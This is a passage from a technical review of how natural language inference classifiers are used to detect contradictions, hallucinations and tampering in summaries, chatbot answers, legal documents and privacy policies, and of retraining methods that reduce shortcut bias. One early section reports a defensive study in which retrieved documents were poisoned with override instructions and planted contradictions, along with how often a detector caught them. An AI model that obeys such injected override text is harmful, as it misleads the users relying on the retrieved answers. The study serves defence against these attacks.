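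They do not report how many unrelated texts they tried, and the 6.5% false alarm rate in Chu and colleagues' test shows that BART-MNLI does not treat all irrelevant sentences this way. Chu and colleagues' irrelevant sentences, however, come from documents cited in answer to the same question, whereas a search for five documents in a small collection can return some about other questions. A false alarm rate measured on one collection may therefore not hold for another.

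Giri and colleagues worked around the problem by ignoring the contradiction score when comparing a document with the answer. Their factuality score $F$ averages the entailment probabilities of documents that show some entailment, and is set to 0.5 if none do. An unrelated document then does no harm. They combine $F$ with a score $C$ for how well the documents agree and an estimated probability $P$ that someone has tampered with them:

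$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 - P)$$

The system flags an answer if $T$ is below 0.5, and lowers $T$ further when $P$ is above 0.7. The rest of the system still uses natural language inference to check for contradictions between the two halves of a document and between documents.

To test it, they altered 30% of the documents in two collections. One was based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and the other contained 40 rules for writing secure software. The table shows how many of the altered cases the system caught.

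| Change to the document | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Secure coding (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to override the original text | 15 | 12 |
| An added statement that contradicts the original | 8 | 0 |
| A misleading qualification | 3 | 0 |
| A name, number or other detail replaced | 0 | 7 |
| A mixture of these | 6 | 1 |

The system missed seven of the 15 added contradictions in one collection and all 12 in the other, even though a check that compares the two halves of a document should suit them. It caught the override instructions mainly because they contain recognisable phrases. Replaced details are difficult to catch because the document can still support the answer. If a document's date has changed and the language model repeats the new date, the document entails the answer, so $F$ is high. Only another document with the original date could reveal the change. In the secure coding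 test, the system caught seven of these changes but also raised 17 false alarms.

These numbers are for the whole system, not BART-MNLI alone, and each row has only 12 or 15 altered cases. Some of the misses may have occurred because the search never retrieved the altered document. When Giri and colleagues used the factuality score by itself, it caught none of the altered cases in the TruthfulQA mixture. They did not intend it to, but the result shows that a design that relies on entailment to avoid false contradictions can miss altered cases.

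Long, cautious wording can lower the entailment score even when an answer is correct. This happened with answers from the language model Qwen 3.5, which used openings such as "Based on the provided context". The system wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of 85 unaltered cases with Qwen's answers, but none with Llama 3.3's. On a collection based on FEVER, the system was right 73% of the time, less than the 85% it would have scored by trusting every answer.

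### Contradiction labels read as factual errors

Some researchers use BART-MNLI's labels as a measurement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) asked four language models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B) 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. BART-MNLI then compared a sentence from each of the 400 answers with a passage from the World Health Organization or a journal article. It labelled 246 of the pairs neutral, 131 contradiction and 23 entailment.

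Hasan calls the contradiction rate of 32.8% alarming and takes it as a direct sign that the sentences diverge from the facts in authoritative sources. But the study reports no human check of the labels, and an answer can be labelled a contradiction without being wrong. For example, if the passage gives the number of dengue deaths in one year and the answer correctly gives the number for another, BART-MNLI may well label the answer a contradiction.

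How many of the 131 are real depends on the false alarm rate for this kind of text, which nobody has measured. If $q$ is the share of sentences flagged, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the true share of contradictions is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The table uses Hasan's 32.8% for $q$ and the recall of 68.3% from Chu and colleagues' test for $r$.

| False alarm rate | Estimated share of real contradictions |
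|---|---|
| 6.5% | 42% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 32.8% | 0% |

If BART-MNLI had the same false alarm rate here as in Chu and colleagues' test, the answers would contain even more contradictions than it flagged. If the rate were one in three, false alarms would account for every flag, even if the answers contained no real contradictions. Either rate is reasonable because BART-MNLI and similar models have behaved so differently on different collections, so the 131 labels are very weak evidence of how often the language models were wrong.

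The study's other measures do not show whether the contradiction labels are correct. Hasan combines the labels with two other scores into an overall factual score. The label score makes up half of this overall score, so the two were bound to correlate, but Hasan presents their strong correlation (0.91) as evidence that the overall score is valid. Hasan also compares the contradiction labels with hallucination ratings from two language models, but acknowledges that the ratings in this analysis were artificial numbers, generated because a data file was missing. The near-zero correlation (0.015) therefore cannot support Hasan's conclusion that the labels and ratings measure different things.

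The missing check is small enough for two people who know the subject to do by hand. They could read all 131 flagged sentences next to their passages, without knowing BART-MNLI's label, and decide whether each one conflicts with the passage, concerns something else or merely adds information. Mixing in a random sample of the neutral and entailed sentences would keep them from guessing the label and let them estimate how many contradictions BART-MNLI missed. Where a sentence conflicts with its passage, they would also need to check which is right, because a passage written early in an outbreak may be out of date.

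Pairing each answer with a passage about a different disease, such as an answer about dengue with a passage about Nipah virus, would give a first estimate of the false alarms without human readers. Hardly any of these pairs could be real contradictions. If BART-MNLI still labelled about a third of them contradictions, the 32.8% would not be evidence of factual errors.

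## Applying a sentence-pair model to documents and generated text

BART-MNLI was trained on pairs of short texts, usually a sentence or two each. To use it on contracts, news reports or a chatbot's answers, a program has to split the texts, choose which sentences to compare, score each pair and combine the scores into one verdict. The model does only the scoring. The other steps determine how many chances it has to make an error and how much each error affects the verdict.

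### Splitting the texts and choosing pairs

Comparing every sentence in one document with every sentence in another gives $m \times n$ pairs for documents of $m$ and $n$ sentences. Comparing the sentences within a single document of $n$ sentences gives $n(n-1)/2$. Doubling the length of both documents quadruples the number of pairs between them. Two documents of 50 sentences each give 2,500 sentence pairs. Twenty such documents form 190 document pairs and 475,000 sentence pairs, and scoring each sentence pair in both orders doubles the number of predictions to 950,000.

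Splitting also removes context. "He resigned in March" may conflict with another report, but only an earlier sentence shows who "he" is.

To avoid scoring every pair, many systems first look for sentences about the same thing. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the system keeps the pairs with the most similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. This search can find contradictions because conflicting sentences often share most of their words. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 correct answers with versions in which only the key fact had changed, and found an average similarity of 0.91. But sentences that agree are just as similar, so a search that returns only a few matches may return no contradictions.

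*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a search for research that contradicts a medical statement. On contradictions in SciFact, an elaborate embedding search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, while a design based on keyword search had 0.750. This measure is 1 if the right result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. However, the paper's contradiction search keeps only sentences with an explicit negation, such as "no evidence of", so it would discard a study that contradicts the statement by reporting a different number.

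### How taking the maximum multiplies false alarms

A document contradicts a claim if any one of its sentences does, so the obvious way to combine the scores is to take the highest contradiction score. The trouble is that one false alarm is then enough to produce a wrong verdict. If the false alarm rate per pair is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance that a sentence with no real conflict gets at least one false alarm against $n$ others is

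$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The table shows this for two documents of equal length that do not contradict each other. The 6.5% is BART-MNLI's approximate rate in Chu and colleagues' test of answers and their sources.

| Sentences in each document | Pairs | False alarms if $f$ = 1% | Sentences flagged if $f$ = 1% | False alarms if $f$ = 6.5% | Sentences flagged if $f$ = 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 10% | 6.5 | 49% |
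| 50 | 2,500 | 25 | 39% | 163 | 97% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 63% | 650 | 99.9% |

Real errors are not independent. A sentence containing "not" may raise many false alarms while others raise none, so the share of flagged sentences would probably be lower than in the table, though the expected number of false alarms would be the same. Assuming independence again, the false-alarm rate per pair would have to be below about one in 49,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm between two 50-sentence documents below 5%.

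Taking the highest entailment score is safer because a claim needs only one supporting sentence, and the MultiNLI model tested on RefNLI rarely labeled unrelated text as supporting a claim.

### SummaC

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of splitting texts and combining the scores, applied to checking whether a summary is consistent with its source document. Earlier researchers had given NLI models the whole document and the whole summary, and in one test the models were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

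SummaC splits both texts into sentences, takes each document sentence as the premise and each summary sentence as the hypothesis, and records the entailment probabilities in a matrix. The paper's example has a document of four sentences and a summary of three:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
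| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot variant, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support for each summary sentence. These values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the third sentence has no support. The summary's score is their average, 0.67. When the model received both texts whole, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91 and failed to detect the unsupported sentence.

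A single wrong entailment score can still make an unsupported sentence look supported. The other variant, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all the scores in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies learned weights to the counts. Laban and colleagues trained these weights on 10,000 examples, with inconsistent summaries made by altering consistent ones.

SummaC tested both variants, SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, on six collections of news summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50%. A MultiNLI model given whole documents scored 61.3%, the best earlier method 69.4%, SummaC-ZS 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%.

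Splitting does not explain all of that gain, because SummaC used a model trained on VitaminC as well as MultiNLI. A separate experiment with SummaC-ZS shows the effect of splitting for each kind of training.

| Document split into | Summary split into | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
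| Blocks of two sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Not split | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting raised accuracy by about 14 points when the training data was MultiNLI alone, but made no difference when VitaminC was added. BART-MNLI was trained only on MultiNLI, so it probably needs the splitting. The score in the last row is low because a single document sentence seldom supports a whole summary.

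Replacing the final average of the sentence scores with their minimum lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. The minimum rates a summary by its least supported sentence, which is closer to the definition of a consistent summary, but a single missed entailment can then give the whole summary a low score.

These scores measure how well a model detects any unsupported content, not contradictions specifically. Laban and colleagues count a summary as inconsistent if it adds anything the document does not contain, even if the addition is true, so neutral and contradictory sentences both count as errors. SummaC-Conv with a MultiNLI model did equally well with only entailment probabilities or only contradiction probabilities (72.6%). This could be because the contradiction probability is high for neutral sentences as well as contradictory ones.

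Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, also use relations within the source and within the output to adjust the labels between the two. They report a gain of five percentage points over other NLI methods that need no training.

### Comparing an answer with other answers

Sometimes there is no source to check an answer against. For these cases, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed asking the language model the same question again and comparing the answers. If the model has reliable information about a person, its answers should agree, whereas invented details should vary between answers.

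The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the original answer with 20 new answers. Each new answer is a premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. A DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scores the pairs, and the program averages the contradiction scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{e^{z_c^{(i)}}}{e^{z_e^{(i)}} + e^{z_c^{(i)}}}$$

As in the zero-shot pipeline, the formula discards the neutral score. Suppose a biography correctly states that someone studied in Leeds, and that 12 new answers repeat this while eight do not mention it. The 12 might score 0.02 each. The eight are neutral, so their scores depend on how the model splits the small remaining probability between entailment and contradiction. If it slightly favours contradiction and they score 0.75 each, the sentence's score is (12 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.75) / 20, or 0.31. If they score 0.25 each, the sentence's score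 is 0.11.

Averaging makes an isolated error matter less than taking the maximum would, because one wrong label out of 20 can change the average by at most 0.05. It does not help when the same wording causes the same error in every comparison. Scoring an omission as a contradiction may be useful here, though, because a detail that appears in only one answer is more likely to be invented.

Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 biographical articles written by GPT-3. They compared the NLI version with one that asks ChatGPT whether each of the 20 new answers supports the sentence. They also tried replacing those answers with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage. Scoring sentences at random would give an area equal to the share of sentences that are of the kind being detected.

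| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Major errors, leaving out wholly invented articles | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| NLI, 20 answers | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT, 20 answers | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| NLI, Wikipedia paragraph | 91.2 | 48.1 | 71.6 |
| ChatGPT, Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The two methods score almost equally in the first column, but high scores are easy to get there because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The gap between the methods is larger for major errors in partly correct articles, especially when a real source is available. These results are for an old language model that made many mistakes. Neither method can catch a false statement that the model repeats every time.

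### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy also compares repeated answers, but it uses entailment to group them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. In the simpler version of the method, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the semantic entropy is

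$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five another, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer.

Wrong labels can raise or lower the entropy. Suppose ten answers all name Paris, but the NLI model fails to label one long answer as entailed by a short one. The long answer then forms its own group, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. The opposite mistake, grouping "Paris" with "Madrid", hides real uncertainty. It requires false entailments in both directions, whereas one missed entailment is enough to split a group. Confusing neutral with contradiction has no effect, because both labels keep answers apart. To save time, the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, so the grouping can also depend on the order of the answers.

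The rule can split answers even when every label is correct. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the language model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method treated the model as uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. They considered a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI for the entailment step but chose GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters, so the 0.79 was not obtained with an NLI classifier.

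Hoche and colleagues tested that step with NLI classifiers. The average similarity score was 0.29 on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". For pairs of a full sentence and the bare name, it was 0.27. Both scores should be close to 1. They then trained an encoder to recognise answers that give the same fact, and replaced the usual comparison in four methods with it. This improved 120 of 126 results. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best of the older methods. One of the four methods originally used embeddings or internal states instead of NLI, so the improvement does not measure NLI errors alone.

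Those diagnostic pairs were chosen to be difficult, and NLI does better on ordinary sets of answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) scores how well automatic groups agree with groups made by a person. An NLI model did better on three of the six scores, a prompted language model did better on two, and they tied on one. Neither works well on incoherent answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the grouping method, reports that many answers sampled with high randomness were nonsensical, which made grouping unreliable.

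Replacing NLI with general-purpose embeddings can hide real disagreements. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) recommends average cosine similarity because two-way entailment treated two accurate descriptions of heating ice, which gave the details in a different order, as different in meaning. But Hoche and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.91 for contradictory answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) partly addresses this problem by embedding each answer together with its question, using an encoder trained to separate sentences with different meanings.

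### Contradictions between legal documents

*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) tested BART-MNLI in a full search for contradictions. Language models wrote 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and inserted contradictions, such as two different deadlines for the same report. Some were within a document and others between two documents.

Their program removed sentences of fewer than ten words, then kept up to five of the most similar candidates for each sentence. BART-MNLI and GPT-4o classified the pairs. A hybrid combined their classifications, using the more confident model's when they disagreed. People labelled every pair that any detector flagged, along with the contradictions that the researchers had inserted. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

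| Detector | Found within a document (of 38) | False alarms | Found between documents (of 51) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 31 | 52 | 34 | 178 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 45 | 96 |
| Hybrid | 34 | 4 | 39 | 20 |

Between documents, BART-MNLI had a recall of 66.7% and a precision of 16.0%, so about five of every six flags were wrong. The hybrid had a recall of 76.5% and a precision of 66.1%. GPT-4o alone found more contradictions than the hybrid but raised nearly five times as many false alarms. The two models must often have made different mistakes, and the more confident one was usually right.

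The recall figures may be too high, because accidental contradictions that no detector flagged were never labelled and so don't count as missed. Precision would probably be lower in real contracts, where contradictions are likely to be rarer than in documents written to contain them. The instructions for inserting contradictions also required direct statements and banned words such as "however" and "may", which real contracts often use.

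### Using NLI only as a screen

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) gives NLI a smaller role. It looks for privacy policies that make a promise in one place and, in another, describe a practice that undermines it. Three language models extract short statements and mark each as a promise or a practice. Several filters and a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI then reduce the number of statement pairs, and three language models vote on those that remain.

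| Stage | 123 policies from 2026 | 115 policies from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of a promise and a practice | 95,585 | 65,021 |
| After matching topics | 53,797 | 41,243 |
| After matching who acts, on what, and under what conditions | 15,112 | not applied |
| After the similarity filter | 3,965 | 9,877 |
| Contradiction score of at least 0.5 | 704 | 1,781 |
| Sent to the language models | 293 | 663 |
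| Confirmed by majority vote | 32 | 79 |

(The 293 include 30 pairs left over from an earlier run. The last cut applied a stricter similarity threshold.)

Of the 956 pairs sent to the language models, 562 had a contradiction score above 0.95 but were rejected by all three models. In one pair, which scored 0.9997, the game platform Roblox promised not to share video data and elsewhere said that it shared usernames and email addresses with event hosts. Both statements can be true. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because real and false contradictions both scored close to 1.

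The screen also seems to miss many contradictions. In a pilot that compared longer passages, the language models confirmed 126 pairs as contradictions, and 112 of them (89%) scored below the NLI threshold. Shorter statements may have reduced the problem, but Brackin did not repeat this check on them. The similarity filter misses contradictions too. In a later run without the final similarity threshold, the share of 2026 policies with a confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%.

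The language models are not a reliable standard either. In the pilot, a human reviewer judged 45 of 71 pairs flagged by NLI to be genuine contradictions, but the language models rejected 57 of the 71. Some of the 562 rejected pairs may therefore be genuine contradictions, and no independent experts have checked the verdicts. Brackin's definition of contradiction also differs from the one used in the NLI training data, because it includes pairs of statements that could both be true but together mislead readers.

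### Making the verdict depend on a question

Two long texts can agree on one point and conflict on another, so a single label for the pair gives a user very little information. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, add a question that specifies which point to compare. "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park" conflict about what Jack is doing but agree when the question is "Where is Jack?" The question does not establish that both texts refer to the same Jack, so adding it addresses only part of the problem of reference.

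Canby and colleagues converted four datasets to this form and tested five language models from OpenAI and Google, with and without the question. They did not test NLI classifiers. The table gives average balanced accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded photo captions from SNLI | 69% | 55% |
| Documents that answer yes or no to a question | 65% | 58% |
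| A generated answer and its sources | 73% | 68% |
| A generated biography and a Wikipedia article | 80% | 59% |

The biographies gained most because each pair of texts had 28 questions on average, and the correct label varied from question to question. Without the question, even the best single label for each pair would reach only 75%.

The second row is closest to finding conflicts between documents, but its gain is less certain. GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing when it wasn't given the question, and excluding that model reduces the average gain from seven points to three. The best single result was 68%, although the researchers agreed with 94% of the labels they checked in that dataset.

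Canby and colleagues also had a language model answer the question from each document and then compare only the two answers, a method that could work with an ordinary sentence-pair model. It did nearly as well as direct prompting on the first two tasks but much worse on generated answers and their sources, 59% against 73%. Short answers can leave out the information needed to compare them. For example, one text may say that the only girl in the class won a race, and the other that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it. The answers may then be "the only girl in the class" and "Charlotte", which do not show that the documents agree.

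## Retraining to reduce reliance on shortcuts

A stricter threshold or a better choice of pairs can hide some of an NLI classifier's errors, but the model still relies on the same shortcuts. Reducing that reliance takes more training. Researchers have tried changing the loss so that the model gains less from using shortcuts, and changing the training pairs so that shortcuts no longer work. Much of this work dates from 2019 and 2020 and used BERT, so the early figures are mainly of historical interest. Ravuru and Srivastava reran several of the methods on BERT and RoBERTa in 2026.

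### Training against a biased model

Ordinary training rewards a model for every pair it gets right, including those that a shortcut would solve. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed giving those pairs less influence. They first train a deliberately limited model, the bias-only model, on nothing but the features behind the shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model as its partner. If the bias-only model gives label $k$ the probability $b_k$ and the main model gives it $p_k$, their joint prediction is

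$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

This combination is called a product of experts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the joint probability for the correct label. Training updates only the main model, which then makes predictions alone at test time.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and a bias-only model that uses only negation words as input assigns a probability of 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 to each of the other two labels. Early in training, the main model assigns each label a probability of one third, so the joint prediction equals the bias-only model's. Each training step raises the correct label's logit in proportion to one minus that label's predicted probability.

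| Correct label | Joint probability of that label | Push on its logit | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the pair is a contradiction, the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, and the pair's influence on the main model shrinks to 30% of its ordinary size. If the pair is neutral, its influence grows by about a third. The main model therefore learns most from pairs where "never" is misleading, the pairs that cause false contradictions. He, Zha and Wang (2019) proposed the same loss at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* and worked out the two extremes. A pair has no influence if the bias-only model is certain and right, and its ordinary influence if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

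Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model based on shared words to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, from 62.4% to 67.9%. A simpler method reached 69.2% by multiplying each pair's loss by one minus the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Neither result measures the effect on false contradictions, because HANS does not separate neutral from contradiction, and Clark and colleagues made their bias-only model give those two labels equal probability.

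Reducing false contradictions would require a bias-only model that includes negation words. He et al. built one from shared words, negation and the difference in length. On its own, it classified 65.4% of MultiNLI pairs correctly. Deleting the pairs that such a model gets right would discard roughly two thirds of the data. When He et al. tried deletion, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs much more than their own method did.

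The product of experts also assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut features reveal nothing about the rest of the pair, which is often false. To test what happens then, Clark and colleagues put a token at the start of each hypothesis that usually gave away the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label it indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned a third. The main model had learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model's prediction and so was biased in the opposite direction. A variant that lets the main model decide how much weight to give the shortcut-only model fixed this, but it raised BERT's HANS score only to 64.0%.

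Someone also has to know the shortcut in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by training a weak model on the ordinary pairs with the ordinary loss, in the hope that it will learn the shortcuts in the data. The main model then learns from the weak model's errors. However, the weak model may also get easy but genuine inferences right, and the method cannot distinguish these from shortcuts.

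In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, a product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. RoBERTa made fewer mistakes on HANS without debiasing, so it had less to gain. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 10% to 54%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three training runs. BERT's HANS score without debiasing also differs by 10 points between this study and Clark and colleagues', which is more than Clark and colleagues gained from debiasing. A small improvement in one of the older papers is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

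### Protecting the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, kept a single model but changed what it minimises. They divided MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of a label with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. At under 1% of the data, it barely affects the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

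$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $g$ for a group, and $\ell$ for the loss on a pair $x$ with label $y$. The training program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws a pair from one group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights, have losses of 0.3 and 1.3, and $\eta$ is 0.1, then after ten draws from each, the harder group has 2.7 times the weight of the easier one.

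At first this barely helped. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it stopped improving, worst-group accuracy on new pairs was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. By then the model classified at least 99% of the training pairs in every group correctly, so no group had much loss left to reduce. The method worked only when they stopped training early, before the model had memorised the rare pairs.

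| Training method (BERT, stopped early) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Drawing equally from all six groups | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Drawing equally from the groups, a seemingly similar method, did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues think it put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others.

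Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracy for several other methods using the same kind of groups, but did not rerun this one. In their tests, the hardest group was neutral pairs with a negation word, which are the pairs most likely to produce false contradictions.

| Training method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 77.0% |
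| SCER, a 2026 method with a worst-group loss | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| Extra weight on pairs that a first model got wrong | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 37.9% | 70.9% |

That group has only 87 test pairs. RoBERTa's improvement from 71.3% to 77.0% is five more correct answers, from 62 to 67, and the three training runs behind each figure were all tested on the same pairs. BERT's larger gains are more convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava report only accuracy, so it is also unclear how many of the errors were contradiction labels.

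### Changing the training pairs

If "nobody" occurs mostly in contradictions, the direct remedy is to add training pairs in which it doesn't mean contradiction. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people create such pairs by editing existing ones slightly so that the correct label changed. As Ravuru and Srivastava note, Joshi and He found in 2022 that the benefit depends on the kinds of edits people make.

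ANLI's writers look for whatever fools the current model. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, traced how the writers' tactics changed over the three rounds. In the first round, the writers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In each later round, they tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models also trained on FEVER and the previous rounds. An expert labelled every development pair with the kinds of reasoning it needs. Numbers mattered in 40.8% of the pairs in the first round, 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third, while pairs that depend on negation became much more common. The writers probably changed tactics because the later models had got better with numbers, but the third round also took passages from outside Wikipedia, where numbers may be less common.

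Adversarial writing can introduce its own artifacts. In the first round of ANLI, 46% of the pairs that depend on numbers are contradictions and only 17% are neutral. A model trained on similar pairs could learn that a hypothesis containing a number is rarely neutral, which would cause false contradictions between reports that give figures for different things. Even so, ANLI seems to help overall, since training on it led to about half as many false contradictions as training on MultiNLI in Chen and colleagues' test on unrelated sentences.

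For WANLI (2022), the language model GPT-3 generated new pairs modelled on difficult ones from MultiNLI, and people then revised and labelled the new pairs.

Román Jaimes automated the whole process in December 2025. The first step is to find two-word phrases that predict a label in SNLI. Each phrase is scored by its pointwise mutual information with the label, multiplied by the logarithm of how often the phrase and label occur together. This ranks common phrases above rare ones without filling the list with "in the" and "on the". "Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction, and all 1,784 of its occurrences in SNLI are in contradictions.

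GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. In one pair, the original premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline, which supports the hypothesis "The boys are outside". The new premise puts the trampoline inside, so the same hypothesis now contradicts it. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must both approve each new pair. The result is 14,631 original pairs and 14,631 rewritten ones.

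Román Jaimes further trained an ELECTRA-Small model that had already been trained on SNLI, using either these pairs alone or these pairs plus an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. The consistency score is the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and the rewritten pair right.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on the new test | Consistency |
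|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| New pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| New pairs mixed with SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

A gain of 17.5 points in consistency on 468 test cases is far too large to be due to chance. Mixing in ordinary pairs also avoided most of the loss on SNLI. Román Jaimes attributes that loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. A simpler cause may be the mix of labels. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral, compared with only a sixth of the new test pairs, which come from the same process as the training pairs. A model trained only on the new pairs may just have learned to choose neutral too rarely.

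This design has a serious drawback for contradiction detection, because GPT-5 mini never rewrites a premise to make the hypothesis neutral. It turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. After rewriting, "nobody is" appears equally often in contradictions and entailments, but still never in a neutral pair. The model can learn that "Nobody is in the pool" is sometimes true, but these pairs include no premise that leaves the question open, which is by far the most common case between documents.

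The instructions to the two checking models make this worse by requiring them to treat the premise as a complete description of a scene, so that anything it does not mention does not exist. Under that rule, a premise about a man on a bench contradicts "A dog is in the park". The rule may suit photo captions, but not separate documents. Román Jaimes tested only SNLI and one small model, and the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the study does not show how the retrained model would handle other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues' word-overlap filter goes in the opposite direction, towards neutral.

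### Fine-tuning on the target domain

A user can train the model on labelled pairs from the material it will check, instead of trying to remove shortcuts in general. SciHal, a 2025 competition, tested this on answers from a scientific research assistant. Each claim from an answer came with the abstracts it cited, and the task was to decide whether the abstracts supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The organisers provided about 3,600 labelled examples for training.

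Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa-v3-large model already trained on MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI, WANLI and one other inference dataset. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.58 on the test set and came fourth in the competition. They also tried a separate classifier that used label probabilities from the same DeBERTa model without fine-tuning, plus a measure of similarity between the claim and abstract, and it scored 0.34. They don't report how the DeBERTa model scored on its own before fine-tuning, so it is unclear exactly how much the fine-tuning added.

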